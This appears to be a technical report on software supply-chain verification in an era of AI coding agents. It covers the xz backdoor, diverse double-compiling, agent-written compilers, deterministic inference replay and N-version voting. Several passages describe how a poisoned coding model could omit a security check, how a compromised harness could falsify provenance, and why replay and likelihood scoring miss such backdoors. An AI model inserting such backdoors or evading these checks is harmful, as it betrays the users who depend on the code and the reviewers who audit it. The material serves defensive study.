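Trusted publishing applies the same idea to uploads. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the registry then accepts uploads with a matching token. These uploads don't need a password that could leak.

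In 2026 Bloom Security found that npm's Trusted Publishing recognized a repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

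A GitHub name can pass to a new owner, for instance when someone renames an account and another person registers the old name. An outsider who obtained the old name could presumably have published new versions of the package without stealing anything. The token would have been genuine, and the repository name would have matched the expected one. Rebuilding the package would not have revealed the attack, because the outsider could have put malicious source in the new repository and built the package from it. Only someone who noticed that the repository's history had changed would have had reason to be suspicious.

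The packages were open to attack, but that doesn't mean anyone attacked them. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one. It also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells security products, so it has an incentive to report large numbers, but even a much lower rate would leave people little time to check a repository's history.

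### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux distributions include. He had been investigating why logging in to some Debian machines took half a second too long. An attacker using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. On affected machines, the backdoor let anyone with a certain key run commands through the remote login program.

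The attacker split the backdoor in two. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The lines that extracted it during a build appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Jia Tan prepared and signed for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Many distributions built xz from those archives.

| Check | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
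|---|---|
| Verifying the signature on the release | No, because the attacker was the authorized signer |
| Reading the repository | Probably not, because the trigger was missing and the rest looked like test data |
| Rebuilding a distribution's package from the same archive | No, because every rebuilder would have reproduced the backdoor |
| Reading the distribution's build provenance | No, though it could have shown that the source was an uploaded archive |
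| Comparing the archive with the repository | Yes, if someone had examined every difference |
| Building from both and comparing the results | Yes, on a system where the backdoor activated |

Comparing the archive with the repository doesn't reliably reveal tampering, because honest archives often differ too. Maintainers add ready-made manuals and setup scripts so that users need fewer tools. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and regards this difference as a feature. The attacker changed one of these setup files and added plausible comments. PostgreSQL, a database project, avoids the problem by making its archive reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository.

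Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the release archive and once from the copy that GitHub generates automatically, and comparing the results. The archive's added manuals should not change the compiled program, but a backdoor would. NixOS, the distribution he works on, could not simply switch to GitHub's copy because building from it requires the tool autoconf, which depends on xz. NixOS used the archive to avoid this circular dependency, so the second build would have to wait until the basic tools were ready.

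However, the malicious script first checked whether it was running on one of the distributions it targeted. On any other system, the two builds could match even though the archive contained the attack, so each distribution would need to compare builds made under the conditions it uses for its own packages.

All these differences existed only because the attacker, Jia Tan, kept the trigger out of the repository. If Jia Tan had put it there, somebody would have been more likely to read it, but the archive would have matched the repository, and every check in the table except reading the source would have passed.

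### What the checks catch in the download library

If B adds a backdoor to the download library while packaging it, honest rebuilders get a different hash. If B builds from an unapproved branch, either the provenance lists the wrong revision or the rebuild doesn't match. A hash comparison would also have caught the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache if Cursor had checked each download against the original in the Open VSX registry.

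If the writing agent W leaves out the name comparison and R approves the change, five rebuilders will reproduce the flaw exactly. The provenance will be accurate and the signature valid. The auditing agent A could confirm all of this without learning whether the library accepts an impostor.

B can also get past the rebuilders by acting like W. If B's agent saves a harmful repair of the build settings to the repository, the repair becomes part of the source, and everyone who rebuilds the library will apply it.

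Provenance is more useful once people know about a compromise. Suppose a compiler version turns out to be subverted. Without records, all 50 of the year's releases are suspect. If the provenance shows that B used that version for only 12 of them, the company can exclude the other 38 from its investigation, as long as B did not falsify the records.

### Recording what an agent did

Standard build provenance does not record an agent's part in writing source code, but projects have begun to record it with simple labels. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model version. An agent may not sign off on a change, because only a person can take legal responsibility for it. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in January 2026, records more detail by linking ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced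 them.

Such labels help honest teams keep track of their code, but a compromised harness could write false ones. A stronger record would be an in-toto attestation, signed outside the agent's reach, listing the model version and hashes of the system prompt, rules files, retrieved pages, tool calls and resulting change. The operator could check most of these against stored copies. The model version is harder to check because an operator who uses the model over a network never sees the weights and must trust the developer about which ones ran. Repeating the session would not confirm the version either, since a model may give a different answer to the same prompt.

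Special hardware might help. Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad that the May report describes, runs builds in a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The processor signs a record of the source, tools and output. In principle, a model's developer could run an agent the same way and use the signed record to show which weights it used. The chip manufacturer would be the root of trust.

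The record must also be hard to rewrite. In the July report, Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol notes that the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to keep logs, but not in a form that lets an outsider check that nobody has changed them. Publishing a hash of each log when it is made would allow that check without revealing the contents, which may include passwords, as in Cursor's breach.

Even a complete and accurate record would not show that W's code is safe, but it would make some faults traceable. If every change included the hash of the rules file that agents had read, the maintainer could list every change the agents wrote or approved while the file contained W's false sentence about host names.

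## How does diverse double-compiling expose a subverted compiler?

If all five rebuilders of the download library use the same subverted compiler, diverse double-compiling (DDC) can expose it, but comparing their hashes cannot. The tester rebuilds the compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated compiler, then checks whether the result is bit-for-bit identical to the executable everyone has been using.

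Henry Spencer described the idea in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it, published the first demonstration in 2005, and proved in his 2009 dissertation when it works. Earlier proposals had also used a second compiler, but only to produce a clean replacement, so users ended up trusting the second compiler instead of the first. Wheeler points out that the rebuilt compiler can be identical to the original, a possibility overlooked in those proposals, and that this makes the second compiler a check on the first.

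### Two compilations and a comparison

Wheeler's notation uses *c* for an executable and *s* for source code:

- cA is the compiler under test, and sA is the source its developers say they built it from.
- cP is the parent, the compiler they say they used to build cA, and sP is its source. The parent is often just the previous version.
- cT is the trusted compiler, an unrelated one that the tester chooses.

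If c(s, x) stands for the result of compiling source s with compiler x, the test is:

```
stage 1 = c(sP, cT)
stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1)
compare stage 2 with cA
```

The developers claim that cA = c(sA, cP). The test repeats that step with stage 1 in place of cP.

Stage 1 and cP come from the same source but from different compilers, so their bytes will almost certainly differ, and they might even run on different kinds of processor. But if both are faithful translations of sP, they do the same job, so given sA they should produce the same executable, which in DDC is itself a compiler. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different executables, but both executables will print 4.

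The tester compiles twice because one compilation would leave two executables with different bytes, and the tester would need to know whether they behave alike. No method can decide that for every pair of programs, because two programs could run the method on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The second compilation lets the tester compare two files byte by byte instead, which is trivial.

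Many compilers are their own parent compilers. The developers compile the new source with an older version, then compile the same source again with the resulting compiler, so that the final compiler benefits from its own latest optimizations. In that case sP and sA are the same, and the tester has only one source to read.

### An honest compiler and a subverted one

Suppose the build service B uses version 5 of a C compiler, whose developers say they built it with version 4. The company that uses the download library wants to check version 5 and picks an unrelated compiler as cT. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

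| Executable | Honest case | Subverted case |
|---|---|---|
| cP, version 4 as published | b58a | 0f62 |
| cA, version 5 as published | 7c1e | e93b |
| sA rebuilt with cP | 7c1e | e93b |
| Stage 1: sP compiled with cT | 41d0 | 41d0 |
| Stage 2: sA compiled with stage 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Does stage 2 match cA? | yes | no |

In the subverted case, versions 4 and 5 both contain a self-copying backdoor, although their source is clean. Rebuilding version 5 with version 4 reproduces the published file exactly, so an ordinary rebuild doesn't detect the backdoor. A malicious compiler can also pass a similar test that compiler developers often run, in which a compiler rebuilds itself until the output stops changing.

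The compiler cT comes from outside the infected line and translates version 4's clean source as written, so stage 1 has no backdoor to pass on. Stage 2 is therefore the compiler that version 5 should have been, and its hash differs from the published one. Stage 1's hash normally matches no other hash, whether or not the published compiler is subverted.

Wheeler recommends doing the ordinary rebuild first anyway. If the developers' own build instructions don't reproduce cA, the tester is missing some detail of the original build, and DDC would fail for that reason alone.

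### What the parent and the trusted compiler must be like

The parent must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from sA. Timestamps and parallel tasks can make the output vary, as in any build, and some compilers choose between optimizations at random unless the tester fixes the random seed. The parent's source also must not depend on anything the programming language leaves undefined, because cT might handle it differently. cT need not be deterministic, since the bytes of stage 1 can vary as long as its behaviour does not.

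A coding agent could not replace the compiler in this test, because its answers vary and its weights have no readable source to recompile.

Calling cT "trusted" means only that it translates one program, sP, correctly. It can be slow, lack most features and have bugs that sP never triggers. It can even contain backdoors, provided none of them affects the test. For example, a cT that inserts a password into login programs would still work, because nobody compiles a login program during DDC. The machines that run the test and the tools that fetch and compare the files can also have bugs or backdoors, as long as these don't affect the test.

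### What the proofs establish

Wheeler's dissertation contains three short proofs in formal logic. The program Prover9 found them, and a separate program, Ivy, checked every step.

The main proof shows that if stage 2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA specifies. It assumes that cT translates sP accurately and that sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately. The argument then takes three steps:

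1. cT translates sP accurately, so stage 1 behaves as sP specifies.
2. sP specifies a compiler that handles sA accurately, so stage 2 does what sA specifies.
3. If cA is identical to stage 2, then cA does what sA specifies too.

A match would show that cA corresponds to its source regardless of how the developers made it, even if they lied about its history.

Another proof shows that an unsubverted compiler will pass. It again assumes that cT translates sP accurately. It also assumes that cP corresponds to sP, that the developers built cA from sA with cP, and that the parent is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA. Under those conditions, stage 2 and cA must be identical, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't reveal which one. The cause could be a backdoor in cP, a replaced copy of cA, a bug in cT or a stray timestamp. The remaining proof covers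 the common case in which an older compiler built cP. If that compiler translated sP accurately, then cP corresponds to sP.

Logic cannot show that the assumptions hold for a particular compiler on a particular machine, so Wheeler compares a passing result to proof in a court of law. Further tests with other compilers can strengthen the evidence.

The first two steps of the main argument also show that stage 2 is sound whether or not it matches cA, so the company could install stage 2 instead of cA. A contributor who signs as Andrius made a similar point in November 2023 in the mailing-list thread *diverse double-compilation*. He argued that compiling B with a trusted A is enough to make B trustworthy, without a further step and a comparison.

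That gives the company a clean compiler if cT is sound, but it leaves the company relying on cT alone and doesn't show whether the 50 releases that B has already built are safe. The comparison helps with both problems, because a match clears the compiler that built those releases, and an attacker has to subvert both cT and cA to avoid detection.

### Four test compilers and GNU Mes

Wheeler's 2005 demonstration of DDC tested TinyCC, or tcc, with GCC as cT. The results did not match at first, and he traced the difference to two harmless, accidental bugs in tcc that ordinary use had not made obvious. It mishandled a conversion between number types, so a tcc built by tcc used six-byte instructions where a tcc built by GCC used three-byte ones. It also stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots without setting the last two bytes. After he worked around both bugs, the files were identical.

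Next he tested two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one malicious. The malicious compiler recognised its own source and a login program, as Thompson's did. Both compilers translated an ordinary program correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. Listing the differences between stage 2 and the malicious compiler immediately showed code that looked for the login program, which no legitimate compiler needs.

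The largest test was of GCC's C compiler, with Intel's compiler, icc, as cT. Wheeler wanted to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was built. He built his own copy of an older version, 3.0.4, because icc could not easily compile three newer versions that he considered. Even then, stage 2 did not match until he had dealt with several problems:

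- The build wrote the name of its working folder into the executable, so both builds had to use the same folder name.
- A build script used an outdated form of a standard command.
- GCC's build process reused one library from an earlier stage when it should have recompiled it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers.

Finding the library problem took a long time, partly because GCC's documentation described the build incorrectly. After Wheeler fixed the problem, all the files matched, including the main one of 6,247,750 bytes. This was good evidence that DDC works on a large commercial-grade compiler, but it didn't show that the copies of GCC in use were free of backdoors. The test also left out the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into an executable, so a backdoor in either could have gone unnoticed.

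The first public use of DDC by anyone else involved GNU Mes, the compiler in Guix's bootstrap chain. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes how developers from Guix, Nix and Debian compiled Mes with three different major versions of GCC and got the same executable each time. They later produced the same executable with tcc.

Wheeler welcomes this as a real application but thinks it adds only limited confidence. Three of the starting compilers were versions of GCC, and the distributions share many components, including the Linux kernel. If a backdoor had entered GCC before the oldest of the three versions, all three could have carried it. Progress since then seems to have been slow. In 2023, in the same thread as Andrius's post, Martin Monperrus was still looking for a ready-to-use way to apply DDC to GCC.

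### What a match leaves open

As with a reproducible build, a match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but not that the source is harmless. Wheeler gives an example from 2016, when users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect such a feature, because the vendor added it deliberately.

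The tester also has to read the parent's source. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 4 and deletes it from the source of version 5. The version 4 executable will insert the backdoor into version 5 during the build. When the company tests version 5, cT compiles version 4's source, including the backdoor, to produce stage 1. Stage 1 then infects stage 2 just as version 4 infected version 5, so stage 2 matches the version 5 executable.

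The proof still holds, because it assumes that sP describes an accurate compiler, and here that assumption was false. But someone who read only the source of version 5 would wrongly conclude that the compiler was clean. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. His safest remedy is to run DDC on every release before anyone compiles with it, and he warns that reading only the first and last versions would miss the attack. Reading every version in between would take a lot of work if agents write the compiler as fast as they rewrote Bun.

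DDC also covers only the components the tester includes. The company could count the assembler, the linker and the operating system as part of "the compiler" and rebuild them all, if it had their source. Extending the test to processors is much harder, because nobody has an easy way to check that two chips are identical.

### Choosing the second compiler after the attack

An attacker can get past diverse double-compiling (DDC) by putting the same backdoor into the trusted compiler, cT, as in the compiler under test, cA. A different backdoor would fail because the stage 2 output has to match cA bit for bit. The attacker also has to act before the test, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will use, and the tester may not have chosen one yet.

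Suppose ten compilers could serve as cT and the attacker has planted a matching backdoor in three of them. If the tester runs DDC with one chosen at random, the attack goes undetected 30% of the time. With two, it goes undetected only if both are backdoored, which has a probability of 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%. With three, the probability is under 1%. In general, if *m* of *n* compilers are backdoored and the tester uses *k* chosen at random, the attack goes undetected with probability C(*m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

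Wheeler suggests several ways to make the tester's choices harder for an attacker to anticipate. The tester could use a compiler older than the one under test, from a copy that nobody could have altered since. Such a compiler could hardly contain a trigger for a program that did not exist when it was written. The tester could also run the test on a different kind of processor, or write a private compiler and keep it secret until the test.

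Few compilers can compile a large compiler like GCC, as Wheeler found with icc. An attacker who knows there are only two or three candidates can try to subvert them all. For some languages, the only compiler is the one under test. The defence therefore depends on how much work it takes to make another compiler.

### Can agents write second compilers cheaply?

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The model use cost just under $20,000, excluding Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests and other parts of the agents' working environment.

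Other languages may benefit too. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar reports that Claude wrote every line of a working compiler for the language Darklang in about a week. He estimates that writing it himself would have taken two years of full-time work.

Many weaknesses of Claude's C Compiler don't matter for DDC. It produces slow programs, and Carlini says it is not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, but cT only has to compile sP. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handled correct C well but was very poor at spotting incorrect C. This weakness is also tolerable because the source of an established compiler has already passed through other compilers.

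Mistranslation is a more serious problem. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs, looked at early results in which Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Regehr then ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's agent Codex to repair. After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool found no more mistranslations.

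With no failures in 200,000 tests, the failure rate on programs of that kind is very likely below 1 in 65,000. But the tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects that bugs remain in how the compiler handles the rest. He considers the original errors basic, and his group never found errors of that kind in GCC.

In DDC, bugs in cT are more likely to cause false alarms than false passes. If cT mistranslates sP, stage 1 will probably crash or produce a stage 2 that doesn't match cA. A subverted compiler would pass by accident only if the bug changed stage 2 in exactly the way the backdoor changed cA. But false alarms can take a long time to investigate, as Wheeler's search through GCC's build process showed.

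Another obstacle is that modern versions of GCC are written in C++, which Claude's compiler cannot compile. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes getting around the same problem with GCC 7.5.0 by having a C compiler build the older GCC 4.6.5 first. A tester could do the same and treat Claude's compiler and the older GCC together as cT, since Wheeler allows cT to consist of several steps. The tester would then have to trust the older GCC's source as well.

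Nobody appears to have published a DDC run that used an agent-written compiler. The closest thing is *rust-gcc*, a version of Claude's compiler meant to replace GCC when building packages from the Nix collection, but it doesn't check GCC. The results so far suggest that writing a second compiler now takes much less effort, though it is still unknown how much effort it takes to investigate a mismatch.

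### How much Claude's compiler owes to GCC

The agents relied on GCC during development. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files that Claude's compiler had handled, and further rounds narrowed down which ones. Codex later had GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler system, as references for its repairs. Regehr adds that Codex's training data included many C compilers, and the same is probably true of Claude's, although the agents had no internet access while they worked.

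All of this makes it more likely that Claude's compiler and GCC share bugs or interpret unclear parts of C in the same way. It is much less likely to have passed a hidden backdoor from GCC to Claude's compiler. In the kernel tests, the agents were looking for files that made the kernel fail, and a well-made backdoor would not make it fail. GCC's public source would not contain the backdoor either. If the agents had copied one, it would be in their own Rust source, where a reader could find it.

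Running GCC's tools during the test would be a greater risk. Carlini's compiler called GCC to produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and it used GCC's assembler and linker in the demonstration video. If a tester built stage 1 with those tools and the tools were also subverted, they could reinsert the backdoor. The released version avoids most of this risk. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* and harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) both say the compiler has its own assembler and linker and needs no outside tools. The related project LCCC still takes some standard header files from GCC, according to its *Getting Started*, but those are text that a tester can read.

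Wheeler writes that, ideally, no version of the compiler under test would ever have compiled cT, even at the beginning of cT's history. Claude's compiler has a less direct link to GCC through the Rust compiler, which turns the agents' source into an executable. The Rust compiler depends on LLVM, which is written in C++, and some copies of LLVM were built with GCC. A backdoor could in theory spread from GCC through LLVM and the Rust compiler into Claude's compiler. An attacker who planted it before 2026 would have had to design it for a compiler that did not exist yet.

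Claude, which wrote cT, may be a more important shared source of compromise than GCC. If it also maintains the compiler under test, a fault in its weights could put backdoors in both compilers. To escape detection, the backdoors would still need identical effects on stage 2. The one in cT would be visible in its source, but a reviewer would have to read 100,000 lines of Rust to find it. Even Regehr, an expert, wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler", meaning one that an AI wrote and no person has read closely.

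A much smaller compiler would suit DDC better, because it has to compile only one program and can be slow. The company could ask agents from two different developers to write one each after the suspect release has come out, and keep both compilers private until the test. An attacker would then need to have compromised both models, or the tools they used, before either compiler existed.

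## Can programs written by several AI agents check one another?

Diverse double-compiling depends on a task having only one right answer, but a request to a coding agent has many. If two honest agents each write the download library's certificate check, they will pick different variable names, test the conditions in a different order and perhaps divide the work into different functions. Both programs may be correct, but their files will not match, and the company that uses the library learns nothing from the mismatch.

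Some of this variation would occur even with one agent, because a single model can write different code when given the same request twice. Engineers have worked since 2025 on removing that source of variation.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a sampler picks one. Operators usually let the sampler pick partly at random, but they can set its "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

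In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model in this way and got 80 different answers.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these scores with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such errors are tiny in a model, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, an error can change which one the model outputs, and every later token is then based on different text.

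The Thinking Machines post, which Willison (2025) quotes, argues that the main cause of the varying order is the load on the server, rather than parallel parts of a chip finishing at unpredictable times, as many engineers had assumed. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The code that the writing agent W produces can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

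Thinking Machines replaced the programs that do these sums with slower versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower versions, cutting the server's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast programs and controls the size of the work they receive, which raised throughput by 15–324% over the slower approach.

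A server may not be fully repeatable even in a mode designed to make it so. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference, the running of a trained model, as deterministic if the same prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores at every position, on a fixed model and set-up. They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs, in four configurations. With a Llama model, three configurations passed every test. In the fourth, the scores computed while the model wrote a text matched those computed when it read the same text back in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With a Gemma model, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test.

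In its developers' tests, the Vosti server's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and machine-checked proofs cover much of its design. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Repeatable inference is therefore achievable, at least for one model on one kind of hardware, but most operators do not get it by default.

### What a replay establishes

If inference is repeatable, an auditor who has the model's weights can rerun a recorded session and check that the same text comes out. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's account of its own system, describes settling disputes by having other parties repeat the request and treating any difference in the output as evidence of cheating.

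Karvonen and colleagues' method doesn't require an exact match. The auditor and the company running the model share the seed, the number that determines the sampler's random choices. The auditor runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, whether the seed would have produced the token in the text or one that scored almost as high. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the auditor could tell almost perfectly whether a company had secretly used a cheaper, compressed copy of the model.

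For the download library, a replay could fill a gap in the provenance of W's changes, because it tests the claim about which model version ran. It would also catch a compromised harness that replaced the model's output. But the auditor needs the weights, which the developers of the leading models do not release, and a record of everything W read during the session.

Replaying a model's work does not reveal whether the model was poisoned. If training has taught W to skip the name comparison in projects with a certain name, the replay will skip it too, and the auditor will correctly confirm that the expected model wrote the code. Qin and colleagues point out that a server can meet their definition and still give wrong answers. Rebuilders who share a subverted compiler have the same problem.

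Hatta (2026, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*) wants to extend reproducible builds to model training, so that outsiders could confirm that the published data and code really produced the weights. Researchers have exactly reproduced the training of a handful of smaller models, but repeating the training of a large one is very expensive. If the training documents were poisoned, even a perfect repetition would produce the same poisoned weights, although outsiders could at least search the documents.

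None of this supplies the independent second opinion that makes double-compiling work. A second model, however repeatable, writes different code from the first.

In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) proposes having several models answer the same request and score how natural one another's code looks. Each model computes the probability of every token in the others' answers, and the pipeline keeps the answer that the other models rate most probable on average. A model that did not learn a backdoor should assign it a low probability.

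McDanel states two conditions: the models must not share the same hidden flaw, and the malicious part must be a fairly large share of the code. Most serious backdoors do not meet the second condition. Suppose a 1,000-token program has an average "surprise" of 0.5 per token, and a backdoor replaces 10 ordinary tokens with tokens that have a surprise of 10 each. The average rises only to about 0.6, and two honest programs could easily differ by that much. A backdoor created by leaving out the name comparison adds no surprising tokens.

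### Comparing what the programs do

Programs with different text can still be compared by running them on the same inputs. Three versions of the certificate check should all accept a genuine certificate and refuse one with the wrong name. This is the basis of N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams separately write a program from one specification, a voter runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer.

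If each version fails on a share *p* of inputs and the failures are independent, a vote of three fails when at least two versions do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

If three versions each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. The main obstacle used to be that writing three versions takes about three times as much work as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made versions so easy to produce that people have started experimenting with the method again. The other obstacle is that the versions may not fail independently, and making them easier to produce doesn't change that.

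### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, tests 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

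Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 student programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

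Every shared fault examined in the early analysis involved programs from both universities, so copying within a university does not explain the result. The faults came from misunderstandings that several people had reached separately. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others, testing whether three points lay on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

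About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones, so the programs that pass an acceptance test could have more similar faults than the programs that entered it. The experiment upset some supporters of N-version programming, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating the results. The 1986 paper does not reject the method but concludes that the gain may be smaller than the theory predicts.

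A 1985 analysis by Eckhardt and Lee explains why writing programs separately does not ensure that they fail independently. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on a given input. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ. The two programs fail independently only if that variance is zero, which means every input is equally hard.

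The variance in failure rates across inputs can easily account for most joint failures. If every input causes 1% of programs to fail, two programs picked at random both fail on an average of 0.01% of inputs. If one input in 50 causes half of all programs to fail and the others cause no failures, the average failure rate is still 1%, but two programs both fail on an average of 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often.

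### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's study with agents in place of students. They combined five harnesses (including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations. Each configuration received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers that Knight and Leveson had given the students.

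Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In 12 of the other 21 cases, the configuration had not delivered the required program. Five other programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 that passed then ran on a million random inputs.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
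| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 702 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115.36 |

The agents' smaller excess, 3.7 times against about 10 for the students, does not show that agents are more independent. The expected number of shared failures is high mainly because the worst program failed so often that chance alone would have made it coincide with the others about 85 times. Within each language, the excess ranged from 17 to 155 times. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those came from different harnesses.

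Most of these failures had one cause. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which is determined by the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than necessary for a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in programs in every language and from several harnesses. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs.

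Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The improvement is real, but much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. At the average failure rate, independence would give 3*p*² = 3 × 0.00038744², or about 0.45 failures per million inputs. The groups actually failed about 290 times as often.

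Much of the improvement also came from outvoting a single bad program. The programs averaged 387 failures, but the worst one contributed 218 of that average, and the other 47 averaged about 173. A group of three can easily outvote one outlier, but not a mistake that two of its members share.

The study also reports that 11,844 groups, or 68%, never failed. Of these, 10,296 were bound to be faultless because they included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed on their own. Voting was really tested only in the 7,000 groups with fewer than two such programs, and it removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs on which programs failed together in every language. In this experiment, voting mostly either removed every failure or failed on the circle mistake.

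One specification, with only one program per configuration, is a narrow basis for general conclusions. The specification has also been public for four decades, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. The models worked from prompts alone, without an agent's tools.

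A set of programs counted as reliable on a problem if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge whether that is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues divided the gain by the gain that independent failures would have given:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability under independence − average reliability alone)

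The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Five independent programs would therefore have reached a reliability of about 0.95, but the real ones achieved less than half of the improvement needed to reach that level.

The choice of model mattered most. When one model wrote all the programs, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Using a single programming language reduced it to 0.37, and using a single style of prompt made hardly any difference. A maintainer who asks one model for three versions, each with a different prompt, should expect little benefit from voting among them.

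Combining different models did not always improve reliability. The most reliable pairing scored 0.97, but one of its members, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. Choosing models carefully does help: the least correlated pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five.

Failures were also more alike on difficult inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allowed. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, compared with 72% on these edge cases. Certificate checks have many such cases, including names with wildcards and certificates on the day they expire.

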